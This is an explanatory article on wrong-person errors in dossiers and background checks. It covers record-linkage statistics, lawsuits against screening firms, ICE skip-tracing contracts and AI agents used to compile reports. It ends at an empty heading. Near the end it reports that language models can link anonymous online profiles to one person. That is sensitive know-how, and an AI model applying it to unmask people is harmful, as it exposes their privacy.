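# Error and accountability when AI agents compile dossiers on individuals

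## How a dossier on a person is assembled

A dossier is a report on one named person, its subject, compiled from several sources for someone who will act on it, such as an employer, landlord, bank or government agency. Companies have sold dossiers for decades, using court files, credit histories, property registers and address lists. AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, now do similar work by searching the web and public records, opening what they find and writing up the result. In both cases, a person or program has to decide which records refer to the same person. Statisticians and computer scientists call this step entity resolution, and mistakes in it can attribute one person's crimes and debts to another.

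Suppose two men named Michael Turner live in the same state. One has a burglary conviction from 2014. The other has never been charged with a crime, and a school orders a report on him because he has applied to be its caretaker. The court's file on the burglary holds a name, a date of birth, and an address that is years out of date. If the report lists the conviction as the applicant's, that is a false match, a record attached to the wrong person. If the burglar had applied instead and a court clerk had mistyped his birth year, the report might have omitted the conviction. That would be a missed match, a record about the subject that is left out of his report. Looser matching rules produce fewer missed matches but more false ones, because they catch more of the subject's records and more of other people's.

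### The conventional process

Long before anyone asks about Mr Turner, a data broker buys or copies records in bulk and keeps them. ChoicePoint, which the credit bureau Equifax spun off in 1997, bought dozens of suppliers, including sellers of criminal records, driving records and tenant checks. EPIC, an American privacy group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in December 2004. Its case page, *In re: Choicepoint*, lists the contents of ChoicePoint's AutoTrackXP report, which included Social Security and driver's licence numbers, past addresses, property transfers, vehicle and boat registrations, bankruptcies, liens, court judgments, professional licences, and details of relatives, neighbours and other people who had used the subject's address. The broker's copy includes any mistakes that court clerks or registrars made in the originals. If a court later clears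 a conviction, the copy still shows it until someone updates the record.

The records then need a common format. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review by Binette and Steorts (2020), describes a pipeline that begins by splitting free text into standard fields, so that a line about John Smith of Main Street becomes a house number, a road, a town and a state. A value put in the wrong field can cause either kind of error later.

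Next the broker narrows the candidates. Comparing every record with every other is impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, so the software sorts records into blocks and compares only within a block. A simple scheme puts two records together if they agree on sex and year of birth. Binette and Steorts point out that this assumes those fields contain no errors. For the burglar with the mistyped birth year, the conviction and the application fall in different blocks, so the software never compares them and produces no score or warning. Some search tools deliberately loosen this step. ChoicePoint offered searches by the sound of a name instead of its spelling, which find misspelt records but also return more records of other people.

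Within a block, the software compares identifiers, the details that can tie a record to a person: name, date of birth, address, registry number. Most systems in practice apply fixed rules, according to Binette and Steorts. An exact rule requires agreement on every field, while a looser one allows a set number of disagreements or measures how many letters differ between two spellings. Georgia's "exact match" law, for example, required a voter's registration to agree exactly with the records of the state's driver services department or the Social Security Administration, so a typing error or a variant spelling could put a valid registration on hold. Binette and Steorts cite research that this burden could fall mainly on non-white voters.

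Loose matching rules also cause errors, because they can merge the records of different people. In the MEDLINE database of medical papers, more than two thirds of authors shared a name with at least one other author, and "J. Lee" accounted for 15,980 of 15.3 million papers. Binette and Steorts also reprint a few public voter records from Durham County, North Carolina, two of which have the same first name, middle initial, surname, age, sex and race but different street addresses and registration numbers. They could describe one woman who moved, or two women. The table doesn't contain enough information to tell, but a matching rule still has to treat them as one person or two.

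If two records score above a match threshold, the system treats them as the same person. Finally, it merges the accepted records into one representative entry and prints it, which hides any disagreement between them. If the conviction gave one date of birth and the driving licence another, the finished report will usually show only one, and the school will never learn of the conflict. EPIC describes the case of Deborah Pierce, whose ChoicePoint report mentioned a "possible Texas criminal history". EPIC argued that the Texas record may have been accurate but about somebody else.

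### How much evidence is enough

ChoicePoint's advertising for one search tool said that there may be thousands of Jane Does, but "there's probably only one Jane Doe ..." on Manhattan's Upper West Side. That probability can be calculated with a standard method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, the guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's record-linkage program Splink, explains the method in full.

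Each identifier gets two numbers. The first, m, is the chance that the identifier agrees when two records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people marry, move and mistype, so m mostly measures the quality of the data. The second, u, is the chance that the identifier agrees when the records belong to different people, and it measures coincidence. Agreement on that identifier then earns a match weight of

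log₂(m/u)

and disagreement earns log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The weights add up. So does a starting weight for the odds, before anyone looks at the identifiers, that the two records belong together. A total of 0 means even odds, and each further point doubles them.

The burglary record belongs to one of the 10 million people in the state. Before any comparison, the odds that its owner is the applicant are 1 to about 10 million, a weight of −23.25. If 1 person in 10,000 is called Michael Turner, and a true match agrees on the name 95% of the time, then m/u is 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500, and the name adds 13.21. The total is −10.04, or odds of roughly 1 to 1,050. The match is still very unlikely on the name alone, because the state has about a thousand Michael Turners.

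Fifty years of 365 days contain 18,250 possible dates of birth, so u for the date of birth is 1/18,250. With m at 0.97, the ratio is about 17,700 and the weight is 14.11. Adding this weight raises the total to 4.07, which is odds of about 17 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. The burglar's own record matches him on both identifiers 92% of the time (0.95 × 0.97), while the thousand namesakes include on average 0.055 people with the same date of birth. Dividing 0.92 by the sum of the two gives 94%.

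That 94% is the system's precision, the share of accepted records that belong to the subject. The 92% is its recall, the share of the subject's records that it finds and accepts. The false match rate is the share of other people's records that it accepts; *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) traces the term to Fellegi and Sunter. The same rule can produce very different values for the three measures.

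| Rule for accepting a record | Precision | Recall | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees, 10 million people | 0.1% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Name and date of birth agree, 10 million people | 94% | 92% | 1 in 182.5 million |
| Name and date of birth agree, 330 million people | 34% | 92% | 1 in 182.5 million |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a false match rate of 1 in 182.5 million for the last row, where two out of three accepted records are wrong. The identifiers are as good as before, but the search now covers a whole country, which has 33,000 Michael Turners, instead of one state.

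Precision is also an average over subjects, so it overstates how reliable the result is for the caretaker. Any conviction that the system attaches to a man with no convictions is a false match. If one resident in ten had a conviction on file, about 100 of the state's Michael Turners would have one, and the chance that at least one of them shared the applicant's date of birth would be around 1 in 180. Across 330 million people, the chance would be about 1 in 6. A man with a name a hundred times rarer would face about a hundredth of the state-level risk. People with common names therefore face most of the risk, and a system that uses one average u for all surnames increases it by giving too much weight to a shared common name.

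The calculation also assumes that the identifiers are independent of one another, as Splink's guide states, but often they are not. First names go in and out of fashion, so men called Michael Turner may cluster in a few birth years. If all of them were born within ten years instead of fifty, the same agreement on name and date would give odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 77%. Fathers and sons who share a name also tend to share an address, so a match on both adds much less evidence than the formula calculates.

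One strong identifier can also outweigh the others. In Splink's worked example, the date of birth and the city both count against a match, by −1.97 and −1.12, but an email address adds 8.00 and the total comes to 9.48, a match probability of 0.999. That probability is right only if nobody else uses the address, so it would be wrong for a couple who share an inbox.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule for linking records uses two thresholds, as *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains. The software links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends those in between to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates the user will tolerate, this rule sends the fewest pairs to the clerk. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, a page of the administrator's guide to one of its record systems,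 describes the same three outcomes, with "unsure" as the middle one. Declining to attach a record because the evidence is too weak is called abstention. It costs money, since somebody has to look at the doubtful pair or tell the customer that the answer is unknown, so a seller who competes on price and speed has a reason to move the two thresholds closer together.

### The agent's process

An AI agent starts work when a request arrives, usually without a database of records to draw on. In outline, it plans searches, opens pages, judges whether each page concerns the subject, summarises the pages it has accepted, and writes the dossier. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) published an open version, with steps that are unusually easy to follow, in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*. It was built for banks, which must check whether bad news about a customer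 points to money laundering or fraud.

The program takes a name, with a date of birth or known affiliations if the user has them, and searches Google. In the published tests it kept the top ten results. It downloads each page, strips out menus and advertisements, and drops any page it cannot read. This step corresponds to narrowing the candidates and has the same weakness, since later steps cannot use any page ranked below tenth. Ranking also adds bias, because pages about a notorious Michael Turner will push pages about an obscure one off the first page of results.

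The program then cuts each page into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and picks the passages most relevant to the question. This step can cause a false match. A local newspaper may give the burglar's age and home town in its second paragraph and describe the burglary in its tenth. If the program retrieves only the passage about the burglary, the model never receives the details that would have cleared the caretaker.

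The language model answers three questions about each page. The first, on identity, is "how confident are you that this document describes a person named [NAME]?", answered on a scale from 0 to 1. The others are how negative the description is and how risky the activity is. Taken literally, the identity question is satisfied by a page about anyone with that name. A news story about the burglar does describe a person named Michael Turner, so the correct answer is 1, whichever Michael Turner the bank has in mind. This is the name-only row of the table above, with a language model reading the name. Nothing in the question requires the model to consider how many people share the name, which u accounts for in the older method.

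Finally, the program averages the page scores for each question. The model then receives all the questions, scores and justifications, and writes a prose summary and a verdict from 0 to 1 on how risky it would be to do business with the person. Two kinds of error can appear at this stage. A fabricated record is a statement about the subject that no underlying record supports, for the subject or anyone else. A misattribution presents somebody else's real event as the subject's, and here it would be the earlier false match, restated in fluent prose with a justification. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that their system may merge people who share a name or fail to connect one person's records under different spellings, and that the model may invent plausible justifications. They also leave open whether the scores are calibrated, so that a verdict of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Without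 calibration, a bank has no principled way to set its threshold.

The argument for using an agent is that it can use details a conventional system discards because they don't fit its fields. A newspaper article may mention an employer, a school, a spouse or a decade, and a model can compare these with what it already knows about the subject. Chernakov and colleagues count this as the main gain over keyword searches. If an article gives a burglar's age as 52 and the applicant is 31, the ages alone rule out a match, without any weighting. But the published test compares average scores for four groups and does not measure how often the model uses details in this way. Prolific computer scientists, standing in for people with nothing to hide, scored between 0.015 and 0.029 depending on the model, and people under US sanctions scored between 0.73 and 0.86. Both groups are easy cases, because a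 much-published researcher or a sanctioned oligarch fills the first page of search results for their own name. The hard case is a private person whose name mainly brings up Google results about a criminal, and the test has no such group.

Agents with more freedom choose each new search based on the records they have already attached to the subject, so an early false match can steer later searches towards the wrong person. A conventional pipeline that scores every record against the same fixed identifiers is less exposed to this problem, though a broker that merges records and then matches new ones against the merged entry runs a similar risk.

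### Who orders dossiers

Employers and landlords are the oldest large market for dossiers. Don McGuffey, a ChoicePoint vice-president, told a California Senate hearing in March 2005 that about 60% of the company's business came from transactions that consumers had started, including job and tenant screening. AI is now used for some of this screening, and in January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, whose AI software rates candidates for employers, over the reports it produces. European directives on money laundering have pushed banks towards searching the news for customers' names, and the Luxembourg system of February 2026 is an attempt to automate that search. Private users need only a chat assistant and a name. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was and was falsely told that he had been convicted of murder.

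The largest documented order comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which pays private firms for "skip tracing", the debt collector's term for locating people through records. In a preliminary *Request for Information (RFI)* on 31 October 2025, ICE told firms to use all available technology, including public records, social media and search engines, before sending anyone to a door, and recommended several sources of verification for each address. The formal solicitation in November covered about 1.5 million cases and assigned each contractor roughly 50,000 last known addresses a month, according to *Skip Tracing Services* (2025), an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. Thirteen firms received contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over two years, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE's Private Bounty Hunters Use AI to Track Immigrants*. Spending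 has since increased, and *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026) counts $57 million in fourteen new skip-tracing actions in August 2026 alone. It gives the original target as 1.2 million people, which is lower than HigherGov's figure.

One of the firms, AI Solutions 87 of West Bend, Wisconsin, sells AI agents. ICE gave it a two-year contract in December 2025 with a ceiling of $48,491,250, according to HigherGov's *70CDCR26D00000006* (2025). Sweetspot, a directory of federal contractors, lists $636,500 committed by ICE so far, little more than 1% of the ceiling. The company's website promised that its agents would speed up finding "persons of interest and mapping their entire network", according to 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents*. That network includes family and associates, so a false match could also draw in a stranger's relatives. ICE told bidders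 to bring "their own internal skip tracing tools", as The Intercept's *ICE Hires Immigrant Bounty Hunters From Private Prison Company GEO Group* reported, so other contractors may use similar software without advertising it.

It is hard to establish how carefully anyone checks the matches. The American Immigration Council found that ICE has not published which databases the contractors search, how they test accuracy or how they correct mistakes. Firms earn bonuses for confirming a location within 7 or 14 days. The October draft also proposed rewards for reports with few errors, but its definition of "verify" included visits that produced inconclusive information about the person's whereabouts. Many of the final contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether they kept that wording. ICE's own officers use a mapping app from the data company Palantir that gives each home address a confidence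 score out of 100, according to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026). Without published calibration, the error rate for addresses scored 80, for example, is unknown.

Matching is also hard in skip tracing. Contractors receive names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers, which is more than the school had on Michael Turner. But the people they are looking for may have moved, so the old address is the identifier least likely to agree with a current record even when the match is true, which means its m is low. A contractor that used only name and date of birth, and was right 94% of the time, as in the state-sized example, would send ICE the wrong person's address about 3,000 times in every batch of 50,000.

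## Wrong-person records in conventional background checks

Regulators, courts and researchers know about wrong-person errors mostly from the checks that employers and landlords order. About 94% of American employers and 90% of landlords run criminal background checks, according to *Written Testimony of Ariel Nelson* (Nelson, 2022), given to Maryland legislators on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for low-income people.

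A false match can involve a completely accurate record. A court did convict a Michael Turner of burglary in 2014, and the only error is linking that conviction to the school's applicant. Screening reports also contain other errors, in which the record does concern the subject but the report presents it wrongly or should have left it out. These errors can lose someone a job just as easily, but better matching would fix only some of them.

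### Faults in records about the right person

Better matching could prevent duplicate entries, but it would require entity resolution on court cases instead of people, so that software can identify entries that describe the same event. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a $2.25 million settlement with RentGrow, a tenant-screening company that compiled its reports from those of other agencies. The FTC alleged that one conviction or eviction case could appear as several entries, making applicants' histories look longer than they were. According to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.25M settlement with tenant screening company* (2026), a law firm's summary, the complaint alleged that this happened even when the underlying data were accurate. RentGrow neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

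A report may also give an arrest without its outcome, which suggests the case is still open. Software can sometimes link the arrest to a later court entry, but only if someone recorded an outcome. Lageson's *Technical Advances in Background Checking* studied 98 New Jersey residents and found 15 whose official state record marked at least one outcome as unavailable. In the same records, 13 people had an arrest still marked as pending, and many of those arrests were more than ten years old.

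Better matching cannot correct a record that belongs to the right person but misstates the severity of the offence. In 2014 Tony Taylor carried his licensed handgun into Minneapolis City Hall without knowing that the building contained a courthouse. He pleaded guilty to a felony that would become a misdemeanour once he completed probation, which he did. In 2020 the screening firm Inflection Risk Solutions reported him to Airbnb as a violent felon, and Airbnb banned him for life. He and nearly 1,000 other Minnesotans sued, and the firm agreed to pay $4 million to almost 40,000 people, according to The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off 'Digital Punishment,' Despite Flawed Data*.

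A broker's copy of a record can outlast a court's decision to seal or expunge the case, so avoiding reports of sealed and outdated records requires fresher data. Nelson recounts that Helen Stokes lost a place in senior housing because a screening company reported two old arrests more than six months after they were no longer public. The National Consumer Law Center's *Amicus Brief Doe v. InformData* (2026) argues that reporting a sealed record is inaccurate because the record no longer exists in law. The problem may be less common than such cases suggest. Chien (2025) analysed thousands of commercial checks and government records and found legally restricted records in an average of about 2% of checks in the states studied.

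Reports can also include records that are too old. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 US law on reports for credit, jobs, housing and similar decisions, generally bars adverse items more than seven years old, though criminal convictions are exempt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found that some firms counted the seven years from the day a court dismissed a charge instead of the day prosecutors filed it. The CFPB told them to stop in *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024). A program can fix this error with a date calculation, but better matching of records to people would not help.

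A broker may miss a record because it never bought the court's file, or because it holds the file but fails to connect it with the subject. Looser matching rules reduce the second kind of miss but attach more records to the wrong person, so a study that counts both missed and wrong-person records is more useful than one that counts only one of them.

### Counting errors against fingerprints

In *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) counted errors in commercial background checks on 101 New Jersey residents, all of whom had faced at least one criminal charge. They compared the checks with each person's official state record, which lists arrests, charges and outcomes and which police link to the person by fingerprints rather than by name. For each resident, they ordered one report from a regulated company of the kind that employers use and another from an unregulated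 people-search service. Interviews with the participants helped verify the official records, which sometimes lack an outcome.

At least one false positive, meaning a charge that the state record did not contain, appeared on the regulated checks of 60% of participants and the unregulated checks of 50%. Missed records were more common, affecting 90% and 92% of participants, respectively. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the counts in Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives*.

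| Measure | Regulated check | People-search service |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| Participants with at least one missed record | 90% | 92% |
| Charges missed, out of 1,323 on state records | 672 | 1,065 |
| Charges reported that state records lacked | 472 | 715 |
| Precision, by charge | 58% | 26.5% |
| Recall, by charge | 49% | 19.5% |

The regulated company found 651 of the 1,323 official charges and reported 472 others, so 651 of its 1,123 charges were right. The people-search service did worse on both measures, although fewer participants had a false positive in its reports. Its 715 unsupported charges were spread across about 50 people, roughly 14 each, compared with 8 each for the regulated company. Errors tend to cluster this way because one wrong match can add a stranger's whole history to a person's report.

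One man's state record listed two drug charges, from 1986 and 1991. His regulated report added 78 more, with convictions for armed robbery, burglary, weapons offences and arson. Stewart described what appears to be the same case in the University of Maryland's *CCJS Assistant Prof. Robert Stewart's latest in Criminology*. The participant had once used an alias similar to one used by a man with a long record, and the matching software combined their records. Another participant lost a job over an assault on a police officer in another state. According to Accurso, the man who committed it had the same name and birthday, and three of the last four digits of their Social Security numbers matched. Few screening firms compare that many identifiers, and doing so here would still have matched the wrong man.

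Lageson and Stewart counted every reported charge that the state record lacked, whatever the reason, so the 60% is not the share of people with a false match. One woman's regulated report concerned the right person but listed an attempted murder charge, brought after a minor collision with a police officer, that a judge had replaced with resisting arrest. State records also have gaps. In Lageson's earlier study, a man's tickets for drinking and smoking in public were missing from his state record because the police had not fingerprinted him. A commercial check that found them would have been correct but still counted as wrong by this method.

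The figures for missed records need a similar adjustment. Some of the 672 charges may be old dismissals that the FCRA forbids a regulated company to report. Participants also had an average of 13 official charges each, so a company could miss one charge for nearly everyone and still find most charges, although the regulated company did not. In both commercial sources, 24 of the 101 participants appeared to have no criminal record.

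The sample limits how far the results generalise. The participants were recruited in one state through legal aid organisations whose clients are likely to have trouble with their records. One regulated company and one people-search service cannot represent an industry. Most importantly, nobody in the sample had a clean record, so the study cannot estimate the chance that a check will attach a crime to someone who does, which is the risk the caretaker faces.

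### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

Name-only matching accepts a record if its first and last names are the same as the subject's or similar, ignoring date of birth, address and Social Security number. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, built a product on this method soon after 11 September 2001. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom American companies may not do business. TransUnion's software compared the first and last names on a credit file with those on the list and added an alert if they matched. *Son of Spokeo* (2021), an account by the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that the software used neither the date of birth nor the middle initial.

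In 2011 a salesman at a Nissan dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because Ramirez's credit report carried the alert "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", as reproduced by the legal publisher JD Supra. The alert was literally true, but a matching name was not reliable evidence that Ramirez was the person listed. The question about "a person named [NAME]" in Chernakov and colleagues' screening program has the same problem, since a correct answer about the name may not apply to the individual being screened. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's observation that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the OFAC list.

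In an earlier case, *Cortez v. Trans Union*, TransUnion had put an alert on a consumer's report even though its own files showed that the alert was for someone else. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled in 2010 that comparing names alone did not meet the FCRA's accuracy standard. TransUnion did not change its method enough to prevent the Ramirez case, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit concluded that it had run "an unjustifiably high risk of error".

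Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period the case covered, and had kept the alerts on the other 6,332 in its own files. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court voted five to four to reduce the class. Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the Court required plaintiffs in federal court to have suffered concrete harm, even if Congress has given people a right to sue over the violation itself. The 1,853 had suffered such harm because businesses had received reports linking them to a terrorist list. An inaccurate entry that stayed in TransUnion's files was not enough.

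Justice Clarence Thomas and the three liberal justices dissented. Thomas argued that the FCRA gave each consumer a private right, and that courts had long treated the violation of such a right as enough to sue. Under the majority's rule, people with a false match in a broker's file have little chance of suing in federal court until the broker sends it to somebody, and by then they may have lost the job or the flat. State courts may be more open. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, August 2026) reports that one California appeals court let FCRA plaintiffs sue without a concrete injury, though the state's appeals courts disagree on this.

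### The rules that screening firms used

Federal agencies have also brought cases against screening firms, and the complaints describe the firms' matching rules in unusual detail. Each firm in the table settled. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) summarises all four cases.

| Firm, agency and year | Rule, according to the agency | A stranger who could pass |
|---|---|---|
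| InfoTrack, FTC, 2014 | First and last name, checked against a sex-offender registry | Any namesake |
| General Information Services, CFPB, 2015 | Employers could supply a middle name but did not have to | A namesake with a different middle name |
| RealPage, FTC, 2018 | Exact last name, with loose matches on first name, middle name and date of birth | Someone with a similar first name |
| Sterling Infosystems, CFPB, 2019 | First and last name, plus either date of birth or address | A namesake with the same birthday, or a father with his son's name and address |

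In the FTC's example of RealPage's rule, a search for Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967, would accept criminal records for Antony, Antonio and Antoinette Jones with the same date of birth. Accepting Antony is sensible because a clerk may have misspelled the name, but accepting Antoinette would recover very few of Anthony's own records and could put crimes committed by any of a large group of women on his report.

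Sterling's rule looks more careful because it required a second identifier, but name and date of birth together had a precision of only 34% in the national Michael Turner example, and an address often fails to separate relatives. In August 2026 a driver sued the insurer Nationwide, alleging that it had given the data company LexisNexis his father's claims history as the driver's own and had left the mistake in place after three disputes (Romero, 2026, *Nationwide accused of wrongly linking driver to his father's claims*). The alleged error came from the insurer that supplied the data, so LexisNexis might have repeated it even with a perfect matching rule.

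Some recent complaints describe matches that checking the other identifiers would have prevented. In 2025 a renter sued over a report to his prospective landlord that included the criminal record of another man with the same date of birth. The two men had different first names, middle names, suffixes and Social Security numbers, according to the complaint, published by the law firm Consumer Attorneys. These are the plaintiff's allegations, but the mismatched fields are easy to check.

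More identifiers would not prevent every error. In 2023 Austin Fraase applied for a maintenance job in Fargo, North Dakota. An employee of Advantage Credit Bureau searched the state courts' website with Fraase's name and full date of birth, and found a speeding conviction that belonged to his identical twin, Aaron. The municipal court had put both brothers in one file and listed Austin's name as an alias of Aaron's. In June 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled that the company had acted reasonably in relying on the courts' website. *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely*, published by Foley & Lardner, which defended the company, reports that Fraase got the job without delay. The employee could have asked why the two first names differed, but the error began in the court's entity resolution.

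The credit bureaus adopted a stricter rule under a settlement with more than thirty state attorneys general. They agreed that from July 2017 any public record on a credit report must include a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth, and that they would refresh the data at least every 90 days. Nelson argues that screening firms should meet a similar standard, since they decide access to jobs and homes.

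### Common surnames and the 2021 opinion

A uniform matching rule produces more errors for some groups than others because surnames are more concentrated in some groups. In the 2010 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of non-Hispanic white people. The ten most common surnames in each group covered 16.3% of Hispanic people and 4.5% of non-Hispanic white people. The CFPB, which assembled these figures, noted that surnames are also concentrated among Black and Asian Americans. It cited an estimate that more than 25,000 people in the United States are named Maria Garcia, with similar numbers named Maria Rodriguez, Maria Hernandez and Maria Martinez.

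This clustering raises u, the probability used in the match weight that two different people share a surname by chance. The 26 Hispanic surnames each cover about 0.96% of the group on average, and the 319 white surnames about 0.08%. Within each group, a chance match on one of these surnames is therefore roughly twelve times as likely for a Hispanic person, so the match should add about 3.6 fewer points to the weight. Across the whole country the gap is closer to threefold, because the Hispanic population is about a quarter the size of the non-Hispanic white one. The gap is wider than that in a county where most residents are Hispanic.

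The number of false matches also depends on how many namesakes have a criminal record. People of colour account for a disproportionate share of arrests and imprisonment, so a Black or Hispanic applicant with a common name is likely to have more namesakes in the databases that screening firms search. In one complaint that Consumer Attorneys published, a man who had lived in Massachusetts for fifteen years and had never faced a criminal charge had his record confused with that of a stranger in Minnesota named Mohamed Mohamud Mohamed. The CFPB based its argument on the distribution of names and did not count how many screening errors fell on each group, so the size of the disparity in practice remains unknown.

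In November 2021 the CFPB put this reasoning into an advisory opinion, a formal statement of how it read the law. The FCRA requires consumer reporting agencies, the businesses that compile reports on people for employers, landlords and lenders, to follow reasonable procedures "to assure maximum possible accuracy". The CFPB concluded that matching records by name alone broke that rule. It gave no safe harbour to firms that used a second identifier, and warned in its announcement that matching on name and date of birth could also produce mistaken identities. Nelson notes that in the opinion the CFPB described the burden of using more identifiers as relatively light.

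The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, along with dozens of other documents, including the 2024 opinion on duplicate and sealed records and a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the Third Circuit's ruling on name-only matching, and the FTC relied on the statute's accuracy requirement against RentGrow in 2026. But a renter or job applicant who sues can no longer cite the opinion as the CFPB's current view, and a screening firm has less reason to expect the CFPB to bring a case over a loose matching rule.

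### The industry's reply

Screening firms often answer that errors are very rare, citing how few people dispute their reports. The most detailed figures come from a lawsuit against First Advantage, a large screening firm. People disputed 17,431, or 0.5%, of the 3.5 million reports it prepared between 2010 and 2013. The firm revised 14,346 of those, and in 13,346 of the revised reports the subject had complained that a public record belonged to somebody else. That is one confirmed complaint of this kind for every 262 reports prepared.

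Nelson, who cites these figures, argues that they undercount errors. Many people who lose a job or a home never see the report, and many who see it do not know that they can dispute it. The firm's error rate also looks lower because the denominator includes applicants with rare names and reports with no criminal record. The rate among reports that list a conviction must be higher, but the figures do not include it. Of the corrections, 93% involved a wrong-person complaint, which makes matching the main source of the errors that people got fixed. At a related First Advantage company, people disputed sex-offender entries 3,726 times in five years, and the firm removed the entry in 3,594 cases, or 96%.

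About half of America's 43 million rented homes change tenants each year. If each new tenancy involved one report, an error rate of one in 262 would produce around 80,000 bad reports a year in housing alone. Richard Williams, who brought the First Advantage case, lost two jobs because the firm twice attributed someone else's crimes to him. It corrected both reports, but each time the employer had already hired another candidate.

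When RealPage settled with the FTC for $3 million, it claimed that the agency could not name any tenant whom RealPage had linked to the wrong criminal record, according to Inman's *Tenant screener RealPage pays $3M for imprecise criminal records tool* (2018). Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit said that the company's documents had revealed more than 11,000 inaccurate reports.

RealPage's stronger point, made in its statement on the settlement, was that most courts do not include Social Security or driver's licence numbers in their public records, which makes applicants with common surnames hard to match. Some courts restrict dates of birth as well. In 2021 a California appeals court ruled in *All of Us or None v. Hamrick* that state rules bar court websites from letting the public search criminal cases by date of birth. The restriction makes people with convictions harder to look up, but it also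 removes the identifier that best protects others with the same name. For Michael Turner, losing the date of birth would turn a probable match into a very unlikely one. A firm in that position could decline to report the record, or send someone to read the court file.

Firms do not always use the identifiers they could get. In one case, a man's report listed him as a sex offender because of his biological father's record. The screening company had bought bulk data with limited details, while the state's files held a birth date that would have ruled him out. The court pointed this out, though the company eventually won. In another case, a judge found that a major screening firm could obtain enough information from its customers and government sources to identify the right person.

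The industry's last argument is that employers can be liable for negligent hiring if they fail to discover that a worker is dangerous. Accurso describes a Boston home-care company that hired a man without running a background check. He had six felony convictions, including one for abusing an elderly client. He murdered a disabled man and the man's grandmother, and the estate won $26.5 million. Settlements in such cases average more than $1 million. Employers therefore have good reason to prefer screening firms that report too much, even though applicants bear most of the harm from false matches.

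Loose matching can also miss real charges, which makes that trade-off harder to defend. In Lageson and Stewart's sample, the regulated company reported 472 charges that were not in the state records and missed about half of the charges in those records. Some omissions may have been lawful, but the false matches gave employers little protection. Fingerprints would reduce both errors because they identify a person far better than names and dates of birth do. Stewart has therefore suggested running more checks through state agencies or the FBI, while acknowledging that such systems may take longer.

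## How well language models match records to people

Most private checks lack fingerprints, so the compiler of a dossier must use other information in the records to tell people with the same name apart. Rules that compare spellings use little of that information. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) cites a standard similarity measure that scores "Robert" and "Roberta" at 0.97 out of 1 but "Robert" and "Bob" at 0.50. The first two names almost certainly belong to different people, while the other two may well belong to one man. A language model can learn from its training text that Roberts are often called Bob. It can also use the occupations, towns, ages and relatives that conventional systems discard. If it does this well, it should attach fewer strangers' records than the name-matching rules that led to a lawsuit against TransUnion.

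### What context adds

OpenSanctions maintains a public database of sanctioned people and politicians, and has to decide whether entries from different lists describe the same person. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes two Austrian records that both listed a substitute member of a municipal council, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. Because the village names differ by two letters and the records came from the same source, a rule gave them a similarity score of 0.97, which is normally high enough to merge records with confidence. A language model rejected the merge because Schlins and Schruns are different places, so the records described different deputy councillors.

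OpenSanctions runs two models on each candidate pair. One proposes a decision, the other looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person decides if they disagree. This restores Fellegi and Sunter's middle category of uncertain pairs, which clerks reviewed. In one case, two records of Chinese politicians matched on name, birth month and ethnicity, and the first model proposed a merge. The second model flagged that one record listed a National People's Congress delegate from Ningxia and the other a delegate from Gansu. It could detect this mismatch only because the records included narrative text, such as descriptions of offices and extracts from Wikipedia. The models also make mistakes with such text, for example when a minister of defence later became prime minister. OpenSanctions picked these examples itself and gives no error rate.

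Language models can even use context to match records that share no name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could tell that two anonymous online profiles belonged to the same person. The models found up to 68% of the true pairs at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none. People who post online for years leave far more to compare than a court file does, so the result shows how well models can match records when they have plenty of context.

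### Rules and models on the same pairs

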